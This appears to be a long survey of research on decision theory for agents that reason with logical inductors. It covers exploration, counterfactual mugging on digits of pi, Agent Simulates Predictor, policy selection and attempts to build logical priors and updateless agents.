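The definition also sets every conditional price to 1 when the condition has a price of exactly zero. By the formula for expectations, an action with a price of zero would then appear to have the highest possible value, so the agent would take it, much as it would under the chicken rule. But the market can price the action at a trillionth of a cent instead, in which case this safeguard doesn't apply and the error remains.

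A commenter under Garrabrant's post pointed out that a modified inductor can solve this particular problem. The agent's utility is the amount it takes, so the prover can prove early on that taking the $10 implies getting $10. If the market gives every proved sentence a price of $1 and makes its prices respect propositional logic each day, the two sentences about the $10 bill must have the same price, so the ratio of their prices is 1. But the example stands for harder cases, in which the agent can't prove the consequences of its actions in time and has to generalise from experience, which it doesn't have for actions it never takes.

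Another commenter noted that agents with a halting oracle can avoid the problem without the chicken rule, and concluded that the approximation, not the ideal, is at fault. That may be right, but an agent without an oracle has to use some approximation. A third commenter asked whether one adversarial trader with most of the wealth is typical of how such agents fail. The reply was that logical inductors are hard to analyse except through bad cases like this one, and that such cases probably correspond to real problems in very capable agents, though this is a difficult question.

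The same construction leads the agent to take the $10 every day if the rich trader instead bets that each bill is worth its face value. The market settles the bets about the $10, which are correct, and cancels those about the $5. Both markets are logical inductors, and each correctly predicts its agent's actions and earnings. They differ in their predictions about the action their agent doesn't take, and the agent that takes the $10 earns twice as much as the other. So "maximise expected utility according to a logical inductor" doesn't determine a decision until someone specifies the inductor, much as proof-based agents needed a specified search order.

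### Forced exploration

The obvious way to settle bets on an action is to take it occasionally. Under *epsilon-exploration*, the agent takes each available action with some small probability ε, regardless of the prices. Since the agent is a deterministic program, it decides when to explore by running a pseudorandom calculation whose result the market can't predict.

This works in the five-and-ten problem. The rich trader loses money whenever the agent explores by taking the $10, so it can't hold the price down forever, and in the long run the agent takes the $5 on only about a fraction ε of days. The agent has to actually explore, because if it never takes the $10, the market cancels the misleading bets and the trader behind them loses nothing. This would remain true under a commenter's suggestion to fund traders to bet that each action has a probability of at least ε, which would make the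 market assign some probability to exploration without making the agent explore.

Exploration can be dangerous, since some actions are too harmful to try even once. An agent that takes a disastrous action with 0.1% probability at each decision has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in a thousand decisions.

Garrabrant considers a different drawback more serious. An agent that explores can take an action either because it looks best or because the pseudorandom calculation required it. The action's results may depend on which reason applied, especially if someone is predicting the agent. He changes the five-and-ten problem so that the agent receives a large reward if a predictor that knows exactly what the agent knows expects it to take the $5.

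As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent's payoff is the bill it takes plus $100 times the market's price for "the agent takes the $5". At first it takes the $5 on 99% of days and explores by taking the $10 on the rest. The market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so the price is about 0.99 every day. Taking the $5 earns 5 + 99 = $104, and exploring earns 10 + 99 = $109. The agent learns that the $10 is better and starts to take it regularly, so the price falls. When it takes the $10 on 99% of days, it earns 10 + 1 = $11 on those days, and exploring with the $5 earns 5 + 1 = $6. The agent still learns that the $10 is better, although it earned about $104 a day when it usually took the $5.

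The agent's observations are accurate. On any given day the prediction doesn't depend on whether the agent explores, so taking the $10 always earns $5 more than taking the $5. But the predictor rewards taking the $5 reliably, and the agent never observes what would happen if it did that.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to copy the agent's choice. If both start by cooperating, the agent does better when it randomly defects, because the opponent can't foresee it, so the agent learns to defect and the opponent learns to expect defection. Conditioning on one's own choice was supposed to let an evidential agent cooperate with imperfect copies of itself, as in Kollin's example. Exploration removes that benefit because the agent learns from random choices that are, by design, independent of the copy's.

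### Predictable exploration

The aspiring security guard in *Embedded Agency* who experiments with theft has the same problem. One response, considered in Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017), is for the agent to explore in a pattern that other agents can foresee, so that it learns what happens when it takes an action reliably.

He finds two difficulties. The first is that if the agent's own inductor can predict the pattern, it can predict the coming action, and the prices conditional on the other actions become unreliable again. The second arises in games. Although predictably taking one box gets the agent a full box in Newcomb's problem, predictably cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma invites the other player to defect, so an agent that experimented in this way would probably learn to defect.

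For games, Demski proposes experimenting with policies instead of single actions. A policy that responded to all the information in the market would be far too large to consider, so he uses smaller policies that set the agent's probability of cooperating based on its estimate of the other player's. His example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than that estimate.

Suppose the payoffs are the earlier ones, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, and NicerBot adds 0.05 to an accurate estimate of its opponent's probability of cooperating, up to a maximum of 1. An opponent that always defects then earns an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, while one that always cooperates earns 3. The opponent's best strategy is to cooperate 95% of the time, which makes NicerBot cooperate every time and earns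 the opponent 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.1. So the opponent can exploit NicerBot a little, but it has a strong incentive to cooperate. When two NicerBots meet, each tries to cooperate slightly more often than the other, and they end up cooperating fully.

If opponents can see when the agent is experimenting with NicerBot, they should cooperate then. The agent would learn that the policy works well and use it at other times. But Demski points out that the simple evidential and causal agents built from logical inductors would defect against NicerBot anyway. A more sophisticated opponent might also defect on purpose, rewarding only policies much more generous than NicerBot to train the agent to adopt one of them.

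To deal with the first difficulty, the agent can use two stages of the same inductor. A market that has run for only a short time can't predict the agent's exploration, so its conditional prices stay meaningful. Other agents that calculate for longer can predict the exploration and respond to it. Using only the short-run market would make the agent predictable but less intelligent, so Demski has the agent use that market to choose a policy for responding to one that has run for much longer. He calls this a "hackish" version of not updating on the results of computations.

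A commenter compares ordinary exploration to the chicken rule because both break as many logical connections as possible between the agent and anything that predicts it. This helps in Matching Pennies, where the opponent profits from a correct prediction, but it hurts when a partner would reward the agent for being reliable. An early choice of policy could in principle keep the useful connections and break the harmful ones. The early market must contain enough information to tell them apart, however, and Demski had no definition of when a market has run long enough for a sensible choice.

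## Not updating on mathematical facts

An agent that chooses its policy early, using a market that has run only briefly, is trying to keep its later calculations from affecting that choice. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) gives the simplest case where this matters, a counterfactual mugging in which a digit of π replaces Omega's coin. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $10 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $100 to an agent that pays when the digit is even. These are the same stakes as before, and paying is still worth $45 to an agent that thinks odd and even are equally likely, but −$10 to one that has computed the digit.

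### What the agent must keep fixed

The agent will pay after computing the digit only if it still ranks its policies by the probabilities it had beforehand. Slepnev calls these probabilities a *logical prior*. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), he argues that an agent needs one to endorse its own successors.

Suppose an agent can't compute the digit but writes a successor that will face Omega and have time to compute it. The agent keeps whatever the successor earns and decides only whether the successor pays. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even, so an agent that considers the two equally likely accepts. It therefore wants a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. Slepnev found this startling, since the digit may be as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

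The agent can't get the same result by refusing to calculate, because other bets reward knowing the digit. If someone offers it $10 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even, guessing is worth $5 on average and calculating is worth $10. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) asks for a theory that calculates the digit for this bet and still pays Omega. Such a theory can treat the result of the calculation as an input to the policy, as UDT does with the observation "heads". At even odds, the best policies are to name whatever the calculation gives and to pay if Omega asks. The agent only has to keep fixed the odds it uses to rank policies. An agent that meets this standard is *logically updateless*.

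### No prior to go back to

A logical inductor doesn't supply such odds. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents this as the second obstacle and illustrates it with another variant of the five-and-ten problem. The agent knows a bit b, which stands for a fact that the agent works out before anyone else. A predictor that is otherwise far more powerful than the agent gives b = 0 and b = 1 equal probability. The agent takes $5 or $10. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0.

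The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1. It is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = $57.50, compared with $10 for always taking the $10. But an agent that consults its inductor after learning b almost always takes the $10. When b is 0, it has nothing to gain from the prediction, and when b is 1, it can't control what it would have done if b had been 0. Exploration doesn't cause the failure this time, since the predictor is strong enough to foresee it. Before learning b, the agent would want to commit to taking the $5 when b is 0, so the design doesn't tile.

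Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. People who have no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players bluff for a similar reason.

A Bayesian agent could choose its policy using its prior over b. Its later beliefs are that prior conditioned on what it has seen, so the prior already covers everything it might learn. A logical inductor's later prices come from further calculation, and its early prices may predict them poorly. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) describes thinking longer as a kind of updating, but an agent that hasn't thought can't tell which policy is good.

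### Agent Simulates Predictor

The same difficulty arises without impossible mathematics. In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a problem due to Gary Drescher, an agent faces Newcomb's problem with more computing power than the predictor. The predictor made its prediction by reasoning about the agent's code, and the agent can repeat that reasoning step by step. The agent then knows what is in the opaque box, and it takes both boxes because doing so earns $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The predictor can foresee this even with less computing power, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to simulate the predictor might have received $1,000,000.

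Patrick LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) proves a version of this for proof-based agents. It uses PA and the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound. Omega fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent looks for proofs about its payoff, starting with the highest payoff.

Suppose Omega searches ZFC proofs up to some length, and the agent searches all PA proofs. Omega's search is finite, so PA can prove the result of that search by writing out every step. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both earns $1,000, and the agent finds no proof of anything better and again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so Omega leaves the box empty.

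The outcome changes if Omega and the agent swap methods. The agent's search is now finite, so PA can prove what the agent does. ZFC can prove that PA can do this, and also that PA proves only truths. The agent can therefore prove, without first knowing the prediction, that Omega predicts one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

A commenter pointed out that in the version that goes wrong, the agent's axioms can't prove that Omega's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be reasonable. It is still worrying that the agent proves that taking one box earns nothing and doesn't prove that it earns $1,000,000.

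An agent that uses a logical inductor can face the problem too. Suppose the agent runs its inductor until day n, while the predictor runs it only until an earlier day, g(n). The predictor then fills the opaque box with $1,000,000 times its price for "the agent takes one box". The agent can calculate this amount, x, so it sees that taking both boxes earns x + $1,000. It keeps taking both, the predictor learns this, and x falls towards zero.

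### Policy selection

Demski's answer is to settle on a policy before the agent has worked out the prediction. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives the agent four steps for the nth decision problem:

1. Run the inductor until an early day m = f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. For example, f(n) could be the logarithm of n.
2. Take a finite list of policies, each a program that receives the prices of day n and returns an action. Use the prices of day m to estimate the value of each policy, and choose the best.
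3. Run the inductor until day n.
4. Give the day-n prices to the chosen policy, and take the action it returns.

With logarithms to base 2, for instance, the agent would choose its policy for problem 1,048,576 using the market of day 20. In step 2 it calculates

best policy = argmaxₚ Eₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]

x stands in for n because n may be so large that the early market doesn't yet trade sentences about it. The market instead evaluates an unspecified problem x whose stopping day is m, and the policy can look up the real n later.

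The agent also explores by occasionally picking a policy from the list at random. The list has to grow slowly because, if it contains too many untried policies, the one with the highest estimate will usually be one that the market overrates. With slow growth, traders can correct the estimates by betting against the whole group of top-rated policies.

Suppose the early market can't yet compute Omega's digit and prices "even" at about 50 cents. At that price, paying has an expected value of $45, so the agent chooses a policy that pays. By day n the agent knows the digit, but the policy doesn't use it. If someone offers a straight bet instead, the early prices favor a policy that names whichever answer has the higher price on day n. Slepnev asked for both behaviors.

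Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). Under the early market's prices, the prediction is still uncertain, so it can depend on the policy. The predictor has time to rerun the choice of policy and respond to it, so a policy of taking one box earns $1,000,000. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the best policy takes one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, adding nearly $50 on average. The agent also refuses to pay the researcher who writes about a scandal, since a policy of paying has the same chance of a scandal as a policy of refusing.

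In another of Demski's examples, the agent's choice depends on what its early market has already inferred. A creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do so than never exist. It chooses to plant them if its early market hasn't established that the agent exists. If the market starts with axioms about the agent, or with the agent's sense data, the agent may infer its own existence before it chooses a policy, and then it has no reason to plant flowers.

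Demski was fairly sure that policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, though he hadn't checked the proof in detail. The agent can stay where it is and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring.

Suppose the early market has a proof that crossing earns 0. The chosen policy then doesn't cross, so if the agent crosses, it must be exploring, and it earns 0. So if crossing provably earns 0, then it does earn 0. By Löb's theorem, crossing therefore provably earns 0. Once the early market has this proof, the agent stops crossing except when it explores. A slower-growing f only delays this. Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the wealth favored crossing. Demski replied that if proofs move prices straight to certainty, that trader would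 lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, but he agreed that the argument needed more checking.

### When to stop the first run

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", mainly because it gives no guidance about f. The following invented prices show how the stopping day can decide whether the agent pays Omega:

| First run stops on | Price of "the digit is even" | Value of paying | Policy chosen |
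|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | $0.93 | −$2.30 | refuse |
| Day 50 | $0.50 | $45 | pay |
| Day 5,000 | $1.00 | −$10 | refuse |

By day 5,000 the market has computed the digit. The price on day 5 may reflect little more than how the designer ordered and weighted the traders, which the logical induction criterion does not specify.

Demski considers this a real trade-off. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in muggings about easier facts, but only because its market leaves more facts uncertain. If the market has run so briefly that it gives even odds to 2 + 2 = 5, the agent will also choose policies for the sake of worlds where that is true, and all the market's other estimates will be just as poor.

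In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very start and deciding at once how to respond. Demski answered that the market's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed a third stage, in which a still earlier market, stopped on day f(f(n)), chooses how to use the market of day f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but also leave more to a very early market that makes silly decisions. He thought no general solution exists, because choosing a stopping day that avoids updating on too little or too much would require already knowing which information is worth having.

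That seems right as an objection to a universal formula for f, but some choices of f may still work well for the problems an agent is likely to meet. Demski would like a method that respects human intuitions about what to ignore. The agent may give control to beings we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

The early market also lacks prices for most of the sentences that come up later. Appel's *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* suggests that an early inductor could store its beliefs as an algorithm instead of a table of prices, so that the later inductor can query it about new sentences. The algorithm might get running time proportional to the digit's position. That time limit raises the same issue as f, since a generous limit would let the algorithm compute the digit.

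Even with a good f, the agent can't reconsider its choice of policy. Demski expects that a chosen policy would seldom have reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could query the inductor about what the other policy would do and then act the same way. But he wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still endorse its earlier choices.

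### Deciding before everyone else

By 2019 Demski had come to doubt that logical updatelessness was the right goal. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* connects the trouble with early beliefs to a problem in game theory. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who has visibly committed to going straight beats one who sees the commitment and sensibly swerves. An updateless agent in effect commits before it looks, so it does well against agents that update.

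Two updateless agents each try to commit before the other, in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The earlier they decide, the less they know about each other and the less time they have to think, even though each must choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an action.

Updating on mathematical facts can also make an agent lose. One commenter imagined playing Chicken against a proof-searching version of UDT with vastly more computing power than a human player. The commenter would go straight, because the UDT agent would simulate this, conclude that swerving was its best response, and swerve. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent loses because it can work out what the other side does and treats the result as fixed.

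An updateless agent coordinates with its later selves by going back to beliefs they all share, but two separate agents have no such beliefs. People who have lived in the same world for a long time tend to agree about it, but only because they have learned from it, so an agent that sets aside what it has learned also loses that agreement.

Demski concludes that agents need to learn which equilibrium they are in, and he finds some learning even in agents that cooperate on the basis of proofs. *FairBot* is a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. In the level-by-level calculation used for modal agents, "PA proves X" counts as true only until X first fails. FairBot therefore behaves like a player in a repeated game who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects.

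Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about ordinary observations. He no longer thinks this makes sense for mathematical facts, but he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently, since he doubts they can be cleanly separated. He mentions the possibility of an agent that learns from experience to act as an updateless agent would, instead of keeping a fixed prior.

### Averaging over many digits

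Before he proposed policy selection, Demski had tried to do without early beliefs. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) assumes a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle, which gives the agent a reliable way to work out what it would have earned with a different strategy. Even with this, an agent that has computed one digit of π sees no benefit in paying. So the agent looks at a long sequence of muggings, one for each digit, and compares the average earnings of its strategies. Always paying loses $10 on about half the digits and wins $100 on the rest, for an average of $45, while refusing averages nothing.

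The agent follows one strategy from a finite list and switches only when another strategy's average is better by more than a small margin ε. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average is at most ε worse than that of any strategy on the list, if the averages converge and early mistakes eventually stop mattering.

The method's weakness is that its answer depends on the choice of sequence. The 10,000th digit also belongs to the sequence that contains only the even digits, where always paying averages −$10. The agent therefore pays or refuses the same request depending on which sequence is used. Demski compares the sequence to a prior, since it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for, and he had no "universal" sequence to offer. The method also ignores any early decision whose effects last forever, and he doubted that one could remove the finite list or the margin.

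### Building a logical prior

Slepnev, Christiano and others tried to construct a logical prior directly at the 2013 workshop. Their first idea was to build random theories one axiom at a time, rejecting any axiom that led to a short contradiction. This approach stalled because a sentence and its negation can both lead to a short contradiction.

A later attempt did better by having the agent sample random proofs from two theories, PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd", with short proofs more likely. One of the theories is inconsistent, but only a long proof shows which. The agent uses the sampled proofs to estimate what it would earn by running each possible program. In one theory a program that pays Omega loses $10, and in the other it wins $100. Because the agent chooses a program instead of an answer, it can also choose one that computes the digit when offered an ordinary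 bet on it.

According to Slepnev's notes, this solves the original problem, given a suitable prior. The designer still has to decide which false theories to include and how much weight to give each. Equal weights don't guarantee equal odds, since the theory with the shorter proofs about payoffs supplies more of the sample.

Garrabrant tried to get the prior from a *universal inductor*. As Appel explains in *Doubts about Updatelessness*, this is roughly a logical inductor that receives no theorems and whose beliefs must also form a probability distribution at every stage. An agent can later condition on the theorems of PA, as a Bayesian would, and its beliefs then behave like those of an ordinary logical inductor. The agent can still use the distribution it had before conditioning. In Garrabrant's design, one part of the agent derives mathematical facts, and another part uses the unconditioned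 distribution to choose a policy for responding to them.

The design failed because a universal inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, but not about what a computation returns. A short program generates the digits of π, and a sequence that matches π for many digits before differing needs a longer one. For example, specifying one altered place among the first million takes about 20 extra bits, so a universal prior gives the altered sequence only about a millionth of the weight it gives π. An inductor that has seen enough digits therefore predicts the later ones correctly without using PA, and it has no reason to pay Omega. Garrabrant concluded that work on uncertainty about axioms had mostly been a distraction from uncertainty about computations.

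### What the predictor changes

Appel questions whether the mugging with a digit of π is a well-defined problem. To decide whether to reward the agent, Omega must work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. Nesov suggested in 2009 that Omega finds the part of the agent's code that computes the digit, replaces its result with the opposite one, and runs the rest. Dai objected that the outcome depends on how Omega edits the code, and asked how Omega would work out what an agent would do if 1 were even. Only an easier question has an objective answer, namely what the program returns if someone *tells* it that the digit is odd.

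In Appel's version, the agent wins $2 if a distant binary digit is 1 and it would have paid $1 after a 0. If the digit is 0, it loses $1 if it pays. Suppose the agent uses a universal inductor that already assigns the digit's true value a probability near 1. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying after a 0 costs almost nothing in expectation, because the agent is nearly certain that it will never see a 0, so it adopts that policy and wins $2. If the digit is 0, it refuses to pay and loses nothing. Over many digits it averages $1 per digit, compared with 50 cents for an agent that always pays.

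This works only if Omega shows the imagined agent a false digit and leaves its beliefs alone. Changing the beliefs too, on the grounds that the agent would have computed a different digit, would require changing the rest of mathematics as well. An inductor contains traders that calculate π by every efficient method, including encrypted methods and some that check themselves for tampering, and Omega would have to make all of them consistently produce the false digit.

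If Omega alters only the calculations it can recognise, the result depends on how the agent thinks. Suppose the digit is 1, and consider two inductors. In the first, traders whose methods Omega can't recognise hold most of the money. In Omega's imagined world, this inductor still believes that the digit is 1, so its agent adopts the policy of paying and gets the reward. In the second, Omega can alter most of the traders. In the imagined world, this inductor believes that the digit is 0, so its agent refuses to pay and gets nothing. Appel considers such a problem unfair, much as it would be unfair to reward an agent for the programming language it is written in.

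Appel then shows that an agent should often update before it chooses a policy. Suppose Omega's mugging depends on a bit that matches an auxiliary bit 75% of the time, and the agent may look at the auxiliary bit first. Without looking, always paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. If the agent looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25, so it should refuse. Looking is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.25 = $0.625 on average, more than the $0.50 from not looking.

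The calculation assumes that the auxiliary bit stays the same when Omega imagines the other outcome. If Omega changes that bit too, the agent may do better to choose its policy before looking at it. Appel infers that an agent should learn everything that the predictor's imagined scenario leaves unchanged before choosing a policy. On this view, the agent is trying to influence the predictor's calculation and doesn't have to care about impossible worlds. But it has to know which facts the predictor will change. Appel's proof also uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover a logical inductor.

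## Repairing or replacing the logical inductor

UDT defines a policy using a list of everything the agent might observe. An ordinary Bayesian agent can make this list in advance, but an agent that learns by calculating has no such list. Partly for this reason, Demski and colleagues write that logical induction "does not support a suitable version of UDT". The early prices in a logical inductor's market can be almost anything, but even if they were good, UDT would still lack a usable notion of an observation.

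### Belief states as observations

An agent that sees a coin land heads learns the sentence "the coin landed heads", but an agent that thinks for another day may not learn any particular sentence. Instead, the price of "the digit is even" may move from 60 to 80 cents because some traders have gained money and others lost it. A list of proved theorems doesn't capture this change, since two agents with the same theorems can have drawn different inferences from them. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the complete list of the market's prices as the observation, and a policy assigns an action to every possible price list.

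To compare such policies in advance, the agent needs a probability today for each price list it might have tomorrow, and the market can't supply one. Each day the market prices finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all those prices is far longer than any sentence it prices. Suppose the market prices 1,000 sentences of at most 50 characters, and writing down each sentence with its price takes at least ten characters. The sentence describing the whole list then has at least 10,000 characters. Running the market for longer doesn't help, because the list grows too.

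### Turning a price change into an update

Sam Eisenstat proposed a repair called *Bayesian logical induction* in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. It starts from a logical inductor whose prices obey the basic rules of probability every day. Every propositional tautology costs $1, and if two sentences contradict each other, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. The standard algorithm guarantees this only in the limit, but the inductors defined in *Universal Inductors* do so every day.

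A sentence is *small* on day n if some trader buys or sells it that day, and *large* otherwise. Since nobody trades large sentences, a designer can change their prices without letting any trader exploit the market. This is safe only if the number of small sentences grows faster than any fixed power of n. Eisenstat sets the prices of the large sentences so that they account for the market's later changes.

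Let Qₙ be the original inductor's price list on day n, and let Pₙ be the new inductor's prices. L stands for one particular list that the market might have, and L[φ] is the price of φ on that list. The designer rounds prices so that only finitely many lists are possible each day, and makes the rounding finer quickly enough that traders can't profit from it. The new inductor has to meet four conditions:

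1. If φ is small on day n, Pₙ(φ) is the rounded value of Qₙ(φ).
2. For any later day m, Pₙ(φ | Qₘ = L) = L[φ]. If the agent supposes that its later price for φ will be 80 cents, it prices φ at 80 cents under that supposition.
3. If the agent supposes price lists for several later days, it uses the latest.
4. Today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by today's probabilities for them:

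Pₙ(φ) = Σ_L Pₙ(Qₙ₊₁ = L) · L[φ]

The sentence "Qₙ₊₁ = L" is large on day n, so the designer is free to choose its price. When the next day comes and the market's list turns out to be L, the second condition gives

Pₙ₊₁(φ) = Pₙ(φ | Qₙ₊₁ = L)

This is ordinary Bayesian updating with the price list as the evidence. The market's theorem prover must also add the true sentence "Qₙ₊₁ = L" to its output. That sentence is too long to affect any trade at first, but traders will eventually reach it.

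The paper also suggests a version without rounding, in which the agent supposes that tomorrow's list is within a small distance of L rather than exactly L. The definition then lets that distance shrink to zero.

### A market with one sentence

Suppose the market trades a single sentence, φ. Its price today is 60 cents, and tomorrow it will be either 80 or 30 cents. If w is today's probability that it will be 80, the fourth condition requires

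0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.6

so w is 0.6. Together with the second condition, this determines a complete table of probabilities:

| | φ is true | φ is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's price is 80 cents | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Tomorrow's price is 30 cents | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

If the price rises to 80 cents, the agent keeps the first row and divides by its total, which gives 0.48/0.60 = 0.80. The agent would do the same calculation if it had read an imperfect test result, even though the price actually rose because wealth shifted among traders.

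*Superconditioning*, which *Coherent Care* mentions, is a general method of this kind. It treats almost any change of belief as a Bayesian update in a larger space of possibilities, as long as no probability rises from zero. The toy market has the same limit. If φ had a price of zero today, the fourth condition would rule out any chance of a positive price tomorrow.

But the four conditions leave too much open. Suppose tomorrow's price could also stay at 60 cents. The agent can then give that outcome any probability from 0 to 1 today, as long as it divides the remainder between 80 and 30 cents in the ratio 6 to 4. It can even be certain that the price won't change. This is true for any number of sentences, because an agent that is certain tomorrow's list will match today's always satisfies the fourth condition.

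This trivial solution defeats the purpose of the construction. Whenever a price moved, the agent would be updating on an event it had given probability zero. It would also contradict itself, since the market's small sentences would probably imply some movement. The logical induction criterion prevents an inductor from repeating a recognisable mistake of that kind forever, but only about sentences that traders eventually trade.

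The trivial solution affects how an updateless agent values its policies. Suppose the agent is offered the earlier $10 bet on whether a digit of π is odd or even, and has to answer tomorrow. "Even" costs 50 cents today, and the market will have computed the digit by tomorrow. If the agent expects tomorrow's price to be $0 or $1 with equal probability, it values the policy "name whichever answer costs more" at $10. Under the trivial solution, it expects the price to stay at 50 cents and values every policy at $5, so it sees no reason to use the answer it is about to calculate.

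### Extending beliefs to long sentences

A UDT agent also needs beliefs about its own replies. To evaluate paying when its price list is L, the agent has to condition on the sentence "my policy pays after L", which is large because it contains L. Eisenstat's conditions don't link such a sentence to the market's existing beliefs about paying Omega.

Martín Soto and Demski worked on this problem in *Logically updateless decision-making* (2023). According to Demski and colleagues, the two added enough rationality conditions to define a version of UDT for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics, but it was "not a very good one" and didn't lead to a tiling theorem. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto concluded from the collaboration that a fully satisfactory implementation of updatelessness doesn't look likely to exist.

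In 2025 Demski and colleagues conjectured that two further conditions would help. One of them, *real-value coherence*, requires the expected value of A + B to equal the expected value of A plus that of B. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that pays expects to lose $5 from the branch where Omega asks and gain $50 from the other. It must then value paying at $45, even if the sentences about its total winnings are too long for any trader.

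Soto proposed the other condition, *universal instantiation*. The market must give every instance of a general statement at least as much probability as the statement itself. If it gives 90% probability to "for every price list, if I would pay after seeing it, Omega predicts that", it must give at least 90% to the instance about a particular list with a million prices. The agent can thus apply what it knows about paying in general to situations too complicated for it to have considered one by one.

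Some version of these conditions might let UDT 1.0 use a logical inductor's beliefs and support a more realistic tiling theorem, but this is still only a conjecture. *Seeking Collaborators* credits Eisenstat with a limited tiling result for decision theory based on logical induction, which Demski hoped to improve. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, describes his plan to study trust using two inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress. That work concerns agents that update, so it does not address the problem with UDT.

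### Early beliefs that answer questions

Appel addresses the same difficulty by proposing that an early inductor store its beliefs as an algorithm. A table of prices cannot cover everything a later self might ask, because there are exponentially many questions of the form "if I take this action in this situation, what happens to my expected utility now?" and an ordinary inductor prices only a polynomial number of sentences each day.

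In *UDT1.01*, Appel favours giving the algorithm thinking time proportional to the length of the question. An agent with less time than that could hardly understand what it was being asked. The agent might get about 12 seconds for the trillionth digit of π and 15 for the quadrillionth, which isn't nearly enough to compute either digit, so it still pays Omega.

The same limit determines when the agent refuses to pay. Suppose Omega uses a sequence of bits that alternates between 0 and 1. The agent can work out bit 206,892,346 almost as soon as it hears the number, so it refuses. It also refuses if Omega specifies the billionth digit of π by saying "one plus one plus one" for several months, because it can finish computing the digit by the time Omega finishes the question.

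A commenter objected that the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether Omega worked out the digit before making its offer and whether it really would have paid. Those questions would be worth asking a real stranger, but the usual problem stipulates the answers, and the agent still has to assign probabilities to the digit's possible values.

An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions one at a time. A trader's bet on one question can depend on the price of any other, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. To keep each trader within its budget, the algorithm also has to calculate everything the trader would spend, including on questions nobody has asked yet.

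Appel's solution is a market laid out like Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many floors. Sentences with n characters are on floor n, and the bank is on the ground floor. Each day a trader carries money upstairs. When it bets on a floor, it may use only current and past prices from that floor or lower ones. It can leave unspent money on the floor for the next day or take it up to the next floor. Winnings arrive at the bank the following day.

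To price a ten-character sentence, the market now has to solve only finitely many problems, each with finitely many prices, and can ignore floors 11 and above. A trader can't overspend, because on each floor it has only the cash it brought or left there. The agent can therefore work out years later the price the day-20 market would have given a sentence that nobody had written down on day 20. Appel shows that other layouts also work, as long as each group of sentences is finite and depends on finitely many other groups.

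Under these restrictions, traders can't enforce the requirement that a rational agent's expected utility today equal its expectation of tomorrow's estimate. A trader could normally profit from any difference between the two, but to find one it has to look at long sentences before it trades a short one, which the hotel doesn't allow. Appel had used a trade of this kind to argue that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow UDT1.01, and hasn't found a replacement.

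There is also a problem with influence, which the agent uses to decide when to defer to its early selves. Traders who bet fractions of a cent can produce a price which implies that some distant decision matters enormously to an early self. An agent that believed this could bind itself permanently to a terrible plan, and the traders responsible would lose almost nothing. Appel thinks an auction would help, because a trader would have to put down a lot of money to claim that a decision is important, but nobody has worked out the details.

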